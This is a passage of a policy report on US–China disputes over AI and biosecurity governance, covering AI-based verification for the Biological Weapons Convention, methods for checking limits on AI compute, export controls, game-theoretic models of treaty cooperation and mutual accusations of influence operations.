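On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. The proposal surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called it "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

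American officials explained it in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the annual meeting of BWC members. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised to discuss "What exactly is AI?" and how it could help against biological weapons. DiNanno listed these uses:

- helping governments to compile and improve their voluntary reports;
- flagging research that might be a problem;
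- monitoring supply chains;
- detecting an outbreak or attack early and tracing who caused it;
- better screening of DNA orders.

Most of these would help a government run its own biosecurity. Flagging research comes closest to verification, but DiNanno did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after an alarm. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a blogger who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that the officials avoided questions about how to prove that such a system is reliable. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on banning attacks on medical and biological facilities.

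Fluegel thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. He says AI could scan public sources for hints of a secret programme, and an American president might support the treaty because he wants to export American technology. Fluegel may be right about the motive, but he warned as early as December 2025 that the opportunity was fading for lack of action, and the American objections in August do not suggest that the speech changed much. Other governments would also have to accept alarms from a system built by a country they may see as a rival.

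### How many false alarms would a detector raise?

Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 laboratories each year, using publications, purchases and satellite images. Five of the laboratories secretly work on weapons. The system flags 90% of those five and 1% of the others. These figures are invented, and a real system would probably make more errors.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
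| Laboratories working on weapons | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Lawful laboratories | 9,995 | about 100 | about 9,895 |
| All | 10,000 | about 104 | about 9,896 |

On average, the system flags 4.5 violators and about 100 lawful laboratories, so only 4.3% of its alarms, or one in 23, are correct. The system is good, but lawful laboratories far outnumber violators, so even a small error rate produces most of the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful laboratory in 2,200.

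False alarms would fall mainly on countries with many laboratories. A country with 1,000 lawful laboratories could expect ten false alarms a year, with about a one in 23,000 chance of having none. The United States and China would each come under suspicion every year even if both were innocent, and a government that wanted to accuse a rival would always have an alarm to cite.

Having human analysts review every alarm would help. If they confirmed 90% of the real violators and wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent laboratories, about four real violators and five innocent laboratories would remain, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be correct. This assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the machine's, but both may wrongly flag a vaccine laboratory with unusual purchases.

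The system would still help governments decide where to ask questions, since a laboratory it flags has a one in 23 chance of being a violator, compared with one in 2,000 before screening. But governments would need an agreed procedure for asking those questions and for visiting if the answers were poor, and the BWC has none. They would also struggle to learn the system's true error rates, because historians know of only a handful of secret biological weapons programmes, too few to train a detector or test it properly.

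### Could governments verify limits on AI models?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on the largest models, because these need many specialised chips. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, using features of the chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. They cautioned that most of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. The main options would check different things.

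| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | What the chips are doing |
| Data-centre inspection | How much computing a site can do | The purpose of the work; sites nobody declared |
| Checks of declared training runs | Whether a developer described a run honestly | Runs that the developer did not declare |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and their purpose | Anything that staff don't know or dare not report |

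#### Chip records

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could register each one at the factory and record its sales. By December 2025 the American company Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long its signals take to reach the company's servers. A register would start with large gaps. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and outsiders know too little to give a narrower range. Tracking features meant to reassure the American government may also alarm China's, whose regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips could be tracked or switched off from abroad.

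#### Data-centre inspection

Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and outside analysts already estimate their capacity this way. Inspectors on the site could count the chips and compare the computation they could have done with what the developer declares. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. If the developer declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations, about two-thirds of the capacity is unexplained. It may have served ordinary customers, but the inspectors would know to ask about it. No agreement yet lets one country's inspectors into another's AI data centres for this purpose.

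The same calculation shows why this method works poorly for biology. This data centre could perform 10²³ operations, the former American threshold for biological models, in about seven hours. An inspector who accounted for 99% of the centre's computing over three months could still have missed the training of three models of that size.

#### Checks of declared training runs

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A checker can then repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and see whether the results match the saved copies. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run divided into 10,000 intervals, those checks would take 0.6% of the original computing. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tested methods of this kind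 in 2023, but on language models far smaller than today's leading ones.

Repeating the training requires the model and its data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen on a secure computer that both sides trust, as in the sealed test described earlier. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the checker must allow small mismatches while still catching real changes.

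#### Whistleblowers

Only an insider is likely to reveal a project that appears in no records, as the Soviet defector did in 1989. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of its AI law in November 2025. Both serve domestic or European regulators. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a military project would risk prison in China or the United States, so an agreement would have to oblige each government to let named staff answer inspectors' questions. Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors would need records or a site visit to check what they say.

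## What do Washington and Beijing disagree about?

Inspectors are useful only to governments that want an agreement. The United States and China both say that AI should be safe, but they disagree about which of them a rule would favour, who should write it, how it would affect trade and which documents it should mention. They also define autonomous weapons differently and accuse each other of covert influence.

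### Which country would a rule leave ahead?

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews, a Russian technology site that drew on Politico. Export controls are one of his main tools for keeping that lead. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad that use the same chips. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

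The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them.

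This limit is better suited to slowing a race to build the largest general models than to biosecurity. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 chips would need about ten years to reach the former American reporting threshold for general models, but less than four days to reach the one for biological models. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train a large biological model without anyone needing a licence.

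Governments can easily agree that AI should be safe while denying each other the means to build it. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, announced an "important consensus" on AI after discussions that covered its safe use (CNA, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*).

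American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials have rejected such accusations. Companies routinely distil their own models, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a Chinese model's ability came from another company's model.

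Both disputes would make an AI agreement harder to verify. An inspector who sends test questions to a model receives answers that a rival could also use to train its own model. A safety test needs thousands of questions, not millions, so the two sides could cap the number. Companies might still worry about the answers to the hardest questions.

Counting chips raises a more awkward problem, because a Chinese company that had obtained banned chips would incriminate itself by declaring them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Even if he is wrong, Beijing would expect Washington to use a register of chips to enforce its export controls. The United States could promise not to, or accept a total without serial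 numbers, but many members of Congress want tighter controls.

China's government regards much of this as containment. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep "their technological edge through monopoly in their quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Xi had warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

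Chinese officials might distrust a safety rule that limits open-weight models, because it would affect Chinese companies most. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear a ban. An American proposal to restrict open biological models might be unrelated to those discussions, but Beijing would have reason to ask whether it was meant to help American companies.

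Many Americans fear the opposite, that China would use talks to slow the United States down. A country that is behind gains from a general pause because it can keep catching up while the leader waits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the technology's rapid advance was "not a reason to pause its further development". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the narrow gap makes agreement harder. VOA reported that he told a panel the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

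Each suspicion has some basis. The United States wants its controls to preserve its lead, and a pause would help China whether or not China intended it to. Both suspicions are much weaker when applied to a ban on a use that neither country needs in order to win. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

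### How can a deal that makes both sides safer fail?

A simple game with invented scores illustrates the problem. Each government either accepts or refuses a limit on some dangerous use of AI, and its score measures how much safer it becomes. The American score comes first.

| | China accepts | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States accepts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

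If each government cares only about its own safety, the deal can work. When China accepts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by accepting too and 3 by refusing. The two governments still need some trust, because one that accepts alone gets 0 and would have done better to refuse.

Now suppose that each government counts the other's gain as its own loss, and so subtracts the other's score from its own.

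| | China accepts | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States accepts | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| United States refuses | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The United States now does better by refusing the limit whether or not China accepts it, and China is in the same position. The limit would still give each country 4 points of safety, but neither government will accept it, so each gets only 1.

The deal can fail even when the rivalry is only partial. Suppose each government subtracts a fraction, *k*, of the other's score from its own. If the other side joins, joining is worth 4 − 4*k*. Refusing is still worth 3, because the side that joins alone scores 0, which leaves nothing to subtract. The deal therefore survives only if *k* is below a quarter.

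A smaller reward for refusing or cheating would also change the result. If *k* is a half, the deal is worth 2 to each side, so the reward has to fall from 3 to less than 2. Inspections can lower the reward by exposing cheating early. For some rules, the reward is low from the start. A government that lets its DNA suppliers skip screening saves them a little money but gains no military advantage over a rival that screens. If the reward for skipping screening is 1 instead of 3, the deal holds until *k* reaches three-quarters.

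Chinese and American experts may have been able to agree on NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) because it concerns non-state actors, and neither government loses when the other stops a terrorist.

Several Cold War agreements fit the game. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals in 1972, but that year they agreed to limit missiles and to prevent incidents at sea. Satellites would have revealed serious cheating on the missile limits, and neither navy had much to gain from collisions. The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also fits, because the Soviet government wanted the weapons and could hide them.

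The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits the game less well. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States only 846, so a government preoccupied with its rival's gains should have rejected it. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it because he wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the confrontation. One could say that his *k* had fallen, but nobody could have measured that beforehand, so the game is better at explaining why talks fail than at predicting when they will succeed. It also treats each country as a single player, although an American company that wants to sell chips to China and an official who wants to stop it have different interests.

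### Who should write the rules?

China wants the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Fu asked the Security Council for a global system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency procedures, as soon as possible. China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. When China proposed WAICO in 2025, its officials called the UN the "main channel" and WAICO a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

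Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site. The organisation is independent of the UN system, and its founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia (Caixin Global (2026)), but no member of the G7 or the European Union signed at the launch. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping countries of the Global South build their abilities, a description that includes no power to inspect laboratories or punish companies.

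In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The Trump administration is very unlikely to accept. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", using the president's word for AI (Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). In New Delhi in February he had argued that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). He wants countries to write their own laws and cooperate only by sharing good practice (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The United States was the only country to push back against joint governance at UN meetings in 2025,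 and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also detected American scepticism about voluntary compacts.

The two positions are closer in practice than in speeches. The United States objects to a global authority but not to every agreement. In September, it accepted a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. China's enthusiasm for the UN commits it to little, since it could block any rule in a system based on consensus.

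Both governments could accept a rule's content and still fail to adopt it because they disagree about which body should issue it. Washington would probably reject a DNA screening standard from WAICO, and Beijing would distrust one from an American-led group. Other countries would then have to choose between standards or follow two. Fu warned the Security Council about this kind of fragmentation. Brazil and Indonesia already have ties to both sides. They are founding members of WAICO and are on the new American list of places with a high risk of chip diversion.

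ChinaTalk suggested parallel national laws for DNA screening, which would avoid most of the disagreement. Kratsios told other governments at the Security Council that Americans would regulate for themselves and "you should do the same for your people". China could describe its own law as a contribution to a UN effort. However, if the two countries later disagreed about what their laws required, no outside body could settle the dispute.

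### When does a safety control become a trade barrier?

Two articles of the BWC are in tension. Article III forbids members to help anyone obtain biological weapons. Article X promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and bars members from hampering each other's development. Article X gave countries that had never wanted such weapons a reason to join. Many developing countries came to read it as obliging richer members to support their biotechnology.

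A government might refuse to license the export of a large fermenter to a foreign vaccine company because the machine could also be used to grow a biological weapon. If it won't disclose the intelligence behind its decision, the buyer's government can't tell whether the refusal is meant to protect the public or a competing company. The exporting government could cite Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and the buyer's government could cite Article X, but the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to decide between them. Many Western governments coordinate such decisions through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 and doesn't include China, Iran or Russia.

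"Unilateral coercive measures" are economic sanctions that a country imposes without Security Council authority. Countries under sanctions argue that the measures obstruct even harmless trade in medicine and laboratory equipment, for example because banks refuse to handle the payments. Exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to decide what they sell. CBW Events calls this probably the most challenging subject before the BWC Working Group. At the August 2026 session, one of the diplomats leading the discussion saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone" for agreement. The delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted, and they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open.

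China publicly sides with the importers. It proposed a General Assembly resolution to promote cooperation on peaceful uses, and in 2024 and 2025 it held biosecurity workshops with Southeast Asian countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). But China has controlled its own exports of dual-use biological goods since 2002, so it cannot object to such controls in principle. It disagrees with Washington about who decides and on what grounds. Beijing can point to the American research policy of July 2026, under which the US will not fund even harmless life sciences research in countries of concern.

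The complaint has already spread to AI. At WAICO's first summit an Iranian diplomat, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, warned that "technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures" would widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Most of the proposed controls on biology would invite the same objection, because they let suppliers refuse customers. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't order a gene, download sensitive data or use a restricted model would want to know whether the supplier objected to the request or to the laboratory's nationality.

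A rule could reduce this suspicion by making suppliers record whether they refused an order because of a safety check or a trade sanction, and by giving honest customers a quick second review. Suppliers couldn't explain every safety refusal in detail without teaching others how to pass the check. Rich countries could also offer free screening software and training, to give poorer ones some benefit in return for a new obligation. None of this would satisfy a government that mainly wants the sanctions lifted, and the consensus rule allows such a government to hold up everything else.

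### Why did the Tianjin guidelines cause a dispute?

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are ten non-binding principles that universities and scientific academies can adapt for their own codes. They include obeying the law, training staff and taking care when publishing results that others could misuse.

China and Pakistan had proposed a model code for scientists under the BWC. Tianjin University then developed the guidelines with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, and they were finished in 2021. When a senior Chinese diplomat presented the guidelines in Geneva, Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* described them as part of China's effort to play a larger role in biosecurity at a time of tension with the United States. Brazil joined China and Pakistan in a statement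 on the guidelines in August 2025 (UNODA, 2025).

The Working Group's draft report mentions the guidelines in one sentence. In an earlier version, members would "endorse" them, which implies approval. By August 2026 the verb had become "acknowledge", which implies little more than that the guidelines exist and deserve a mention. Iran suggested "take note", which in diplomatic usage implies no approval. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Russia indicated that it disagreed. China replied that it had already given up "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events reported no settlement by the end of the session.

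The American delegation probably had no great objection to the principles, since an American university helped to write them. More likely, it didn't want a treaty document to credit a Chinese initiative named after a Chinese city, and China's resistance suggests that the credit is much of what China wants. The United States may also fear that once members have acknowledged a voluntary code, governments at a later conference will treat it as something members are expected to follow.

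The delegates could list the principles without Tianjin's name, or name Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership beside it. The second option would let both countries claim credit. The joint statement on biosecurity names both an American and a Chinese organisation, so neither country has to accept the other as its sole author.

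## How do accusations of foreign influence affect an agreement?

American and Chinese officials accuse each other's governments of covert influence while also discussing AI safety. The accusations concern three activities: influence operations, which are covert attempts by a state to shape opinion or policy in another country; the use of money or personal ties to gain sway over scientific research; and pressure, much of it open, on another country's policy debate or on an international body. Both countries have run covert campaigns, but the evidence that China organised American opposition to AI is weak.

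### Covert campaigns to shape opinion

AI companies can detect some influence operations because the operators use their chatbots. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). One of these four, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write short comments. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told reporters that the operations had mostly ended before they reached large audiences, and that AI had not generally brought them more engagement (GBH).

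In February 2026 OpenAI described a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), the tactics OpenAI found included thousands of fake accounts, some of which filed complaints against dissidents' accounts.

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two more operations, which dealt with AI itself. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. They posed as Americans on X and added links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign criticised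 American trade and technology policy, and its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. Linked accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

Few people noticed either campaign. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of how far an operation spreads. In October, it put a Russian operation in Category Five. That operation had set up a fake think tank in Latin America with local employees who did not know whom they worked for, and it probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly (CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*).

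OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and it reported in February that China's plans for such operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models. It may therefore have missed other campaigns. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, because it needs data centres and was itself a target. However, it played down the effect of the campaigns, which makes its account more credible.

The evidence for an American campaign is stronger, because a senior defence official acknowledged the campaign. Reuters reported in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) that the US armed forces used fake accounts from spring 2020 to mid-2021 to discredit Chinese vaccines. It found at least 300 accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked China's masks, tests and Sinovac vaccine. Other accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccines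 contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. An officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." At least six senior American diplomats had objected, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass them.

The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but the country had already had a scare over a dengue vaccine. The White House ordered the armed forces to stop the posts in spring 2021. The Pentagon later gave diplomats back some control over such operations and restricted messages aimed at whole populations.

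In response, a Pentagon spokeswoman said that China had begun a disinformation campaign blaming the United States for COVID-19, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had long maintained that the US government manipulates social media. Both accusations had some basis. American prosecutors have accused Chinese intelligence officers of using fake accounts to spread the story that the virus came from Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland. Reuters also reported that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to spread criticism of Xi's government on Chinese social media.

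The vaccine campaign matters more to an agreement on biology than the Chinese posts about electricity do. In an epidemic, governments need people abroad to trust medical advice and supplies, even from a rival. Beijing can reasonably ask whether Washington would put health before rivalry in the next epidemic.

### Research ties and the origin of COVID-19

The United States gained very little influence over the Wuhan Institute of Virology by funding its research, although people who worry about research ties usually fear that a foreign funder will sway scientists. In 2014 NIH gave a grant for research on bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the institute over five years. After the pandemic began, NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them. In 2023 the US health department barred the institute from federal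 funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five.

NIH said the viruses in the experiments it had funded were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. This does not rule out an accident with a different virus. Investigators disagree about whether such an accident happened, and most have little confidence in their answer. The table lists the main published judgements up to mid-2025.

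| Body | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (January 2025) | A research-related origin is more likely | Low |
| FBI (2023) | A laboratory incident is more likely | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | A laboratory incident is more likely | Low |
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2023) | Natural exposure to an infected animal is more likely | Low |
| WHO expert group (June 2025) | Available evidence favours spread from animals, but a laboratory accident remains possible | No formal level |
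| China's government (April 2025) | A laboratory leak is "extremely unlikely", and investigators should look in the United States | No formal level |

"Low confidence" means the information is fragmentary or unreliable. The CIA was undecided until 2025, and officials attributed its change of position to a new analysis rather than new evidence. The American agencies all agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

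The WHO group had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about safety in the city's laboratories. China did not provide them, and the group said that without them it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. China says it shared what it had. Its claim that the virus may have first circulated in the United States has little support outside China.

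China's refusal is a good reason to doubt that it would report an accident promptly, but it does not show that an accident happened. Even so, American policy has treated the question as nearly settled. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. It issued its order against dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and the ban on federal funding for entities of concern followed in 2026. Robert Kadlec, a health official in Trump's first administration, concluded in a July 2025 report that the virus escaped from a laboratory, according to an annotated bibliography for the Livermore biosecurity workshop (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026). He wants governments to treat secretive, state-linked research as a security problem as well as a medical one.

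A rule against secrecy would make sense whatever the origin of COVID-19, but it would probably never take effect if China first had to accept the American account of how the pandemic began.

### Did China influence the WHO?

When Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, he cited its handling of COVID-19 and the "inappropriate political influence" of member states. China did influence the first major inquiry into the virus's origin. The joint team of early 2021 had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts, and called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

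This is evidence of pressure on one report, not of control over the organisation. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, said when the report came out that the theory needed further investigation. The Associated Press obtained recordings from January 2020 in which WHO officials complained privately that China was slow to share data, while they praised it in public. The WHO needed China's permission to enter the country, so its officials had reason to be polite. An inspectorate with its own right of entry would be less exposed to such pressure.

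### Who is behind calls to slow AI down?

In 2026, American investors, industry groups and politicians began to claim that China was behind local opposition to data centres. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, spoke of "foreign-sourced dark money". Axios reported in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) that pro-AI groups had been tracking messages they believed came from bots.

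The fullest case is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, blames three sources:

- **Chinese and Russian state media.** Outlets such as *China Daily* have published stories about data centres and rising electricity bills. They did so under their own names, and many American outlets have covered the same subject.
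- **Neville Roy Singham's network.** Singham is an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing non-profits in the United States. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that they coordinate their work and closely follow Chinese government positions. One of them, CodePink, campaigns against data centres.
- **European billionaires.** Swiss and British donors have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups over many years, for many causes. For example, a Swiss donor's foundation gave $1.26 million to one of more than 230 groups that signed a letter demanding a pause in building data centres.

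The Singham network is the most serious of these, because it combines money, coordination and sympathy for Beijing. But the Bitcoin Policy Institute does not show that the Chinese government paid for or directed the campaign against data centres. It also acknowledges that nobody has charged any group in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to register if they do political work at a foreign government's direction or request. The European donations are not evidence about China.

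Independent researchers have found little evidence for the wider claim. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online debate. In a year of monitoring, it had found two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that sometimes mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to earn money (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*). Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign campaigns, said his team "haven't found much" (Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). He could not rule out secret payments but saw no need for them, because the opponents were real people with real views. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

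Some of the accusations were careless. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that a local non-profit was working for China and that millions of dollars were involved. Michigan Public reports that the non-profit's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in the previous decade.

A case in Landover, Maryland, is less clear. A petition against a $5 billion data centre had 180 signatures when the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which has ties to Singham's network, began to promote it. It later had more than 20,000. *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), an opinion article in RedState, treats this as help for Beijing. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the petition, agreed that the party's video had helped it reach more people but said she had taken no money from groups connected to China.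 The party's support may well have mattered, but thousands of people had their own reasons to sign.

Members of Congress have pressed the claim regardless. In June Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", and in July Gooden (2026) asked it to check whether AI advocacy groups were disclosing foreign money. Jason Smith, who chairs the House tax committee, said his staff had traced Chinese money to groups organising protests (NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). The case will be much stronger if his staff publish records of these payments. When asked in June about Chinese funding of the protests, Trump replied "No, I'm not worried about it" and mentioned his good meeting with China (E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*).

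Chinese state media make the opposite accusation. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) points out that the same companies were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares. The accusation is partly true, since Amodei had openly asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers to protect the American lead. That does not make his safety concerns false. Two days after his essay, a Chinese standards body published a framework that warned of the same danger, AI systems that improve themselves.

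A proposal to slow AI down can look like a Chinese plot to people in Washington and an American one to people in Beijing. Anyone who makes such a proposal has to expect both accusations, and neither helps a government judge whether the proposal would reduce the risk.

China also accuses the United States of using AI as a literal weapon, as its state security minister did when he wrote about strikes on Iran. American officials have acknowledged using AI to help find targets, so the dispute is about whether this is acceptable.

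### How does distrust weaken an agreement?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the two presidents met in September 2026, argues that the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons may come more from governments' perceptions of each other than from their capabilities. Its author, Nathan Paxton, notes that biological tools can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, so a government has to judge a rival's intent from ambiguous signs. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one subject to another.

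Paxton applies this to AI. Prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing in the gains of AI, and some also say it has a 10–25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both may conclude that Washington wants sole control of something extremely dangerous, and may come to suspect American biological research too. If China expanded its own defensive work in response, the United States could see that as a threat. This is a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions make the other feel less safe.

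Paxton offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their view of American biology. Others doubt that a biological arms race is near. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, in an article summarised by Graham and colleagues, argue that states have struggled to find military uses for biological weapons and that new technology does not automatically lead to new programmes. But the mechanism Paxton describes could do harm even without an arms race, if it made each government less sure that the other would keep its word.

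In the first game in the discussion of rivalry, a government that accepted a limit scored 4 if the other government accepted too and 0 if it refused. A government that refused scored 3 if the other accepted and 1 if both refused. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing will accept with probability *p*. Accepting then scores 4*p* on average and refusing scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so Washington should accept only if *p* is above one half. If an exposed influence operation lowers Washington's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40%, Washington will refuse a limit that would still make both countries safer, although neither country's interests have changed.

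#### Safety data as intelligence

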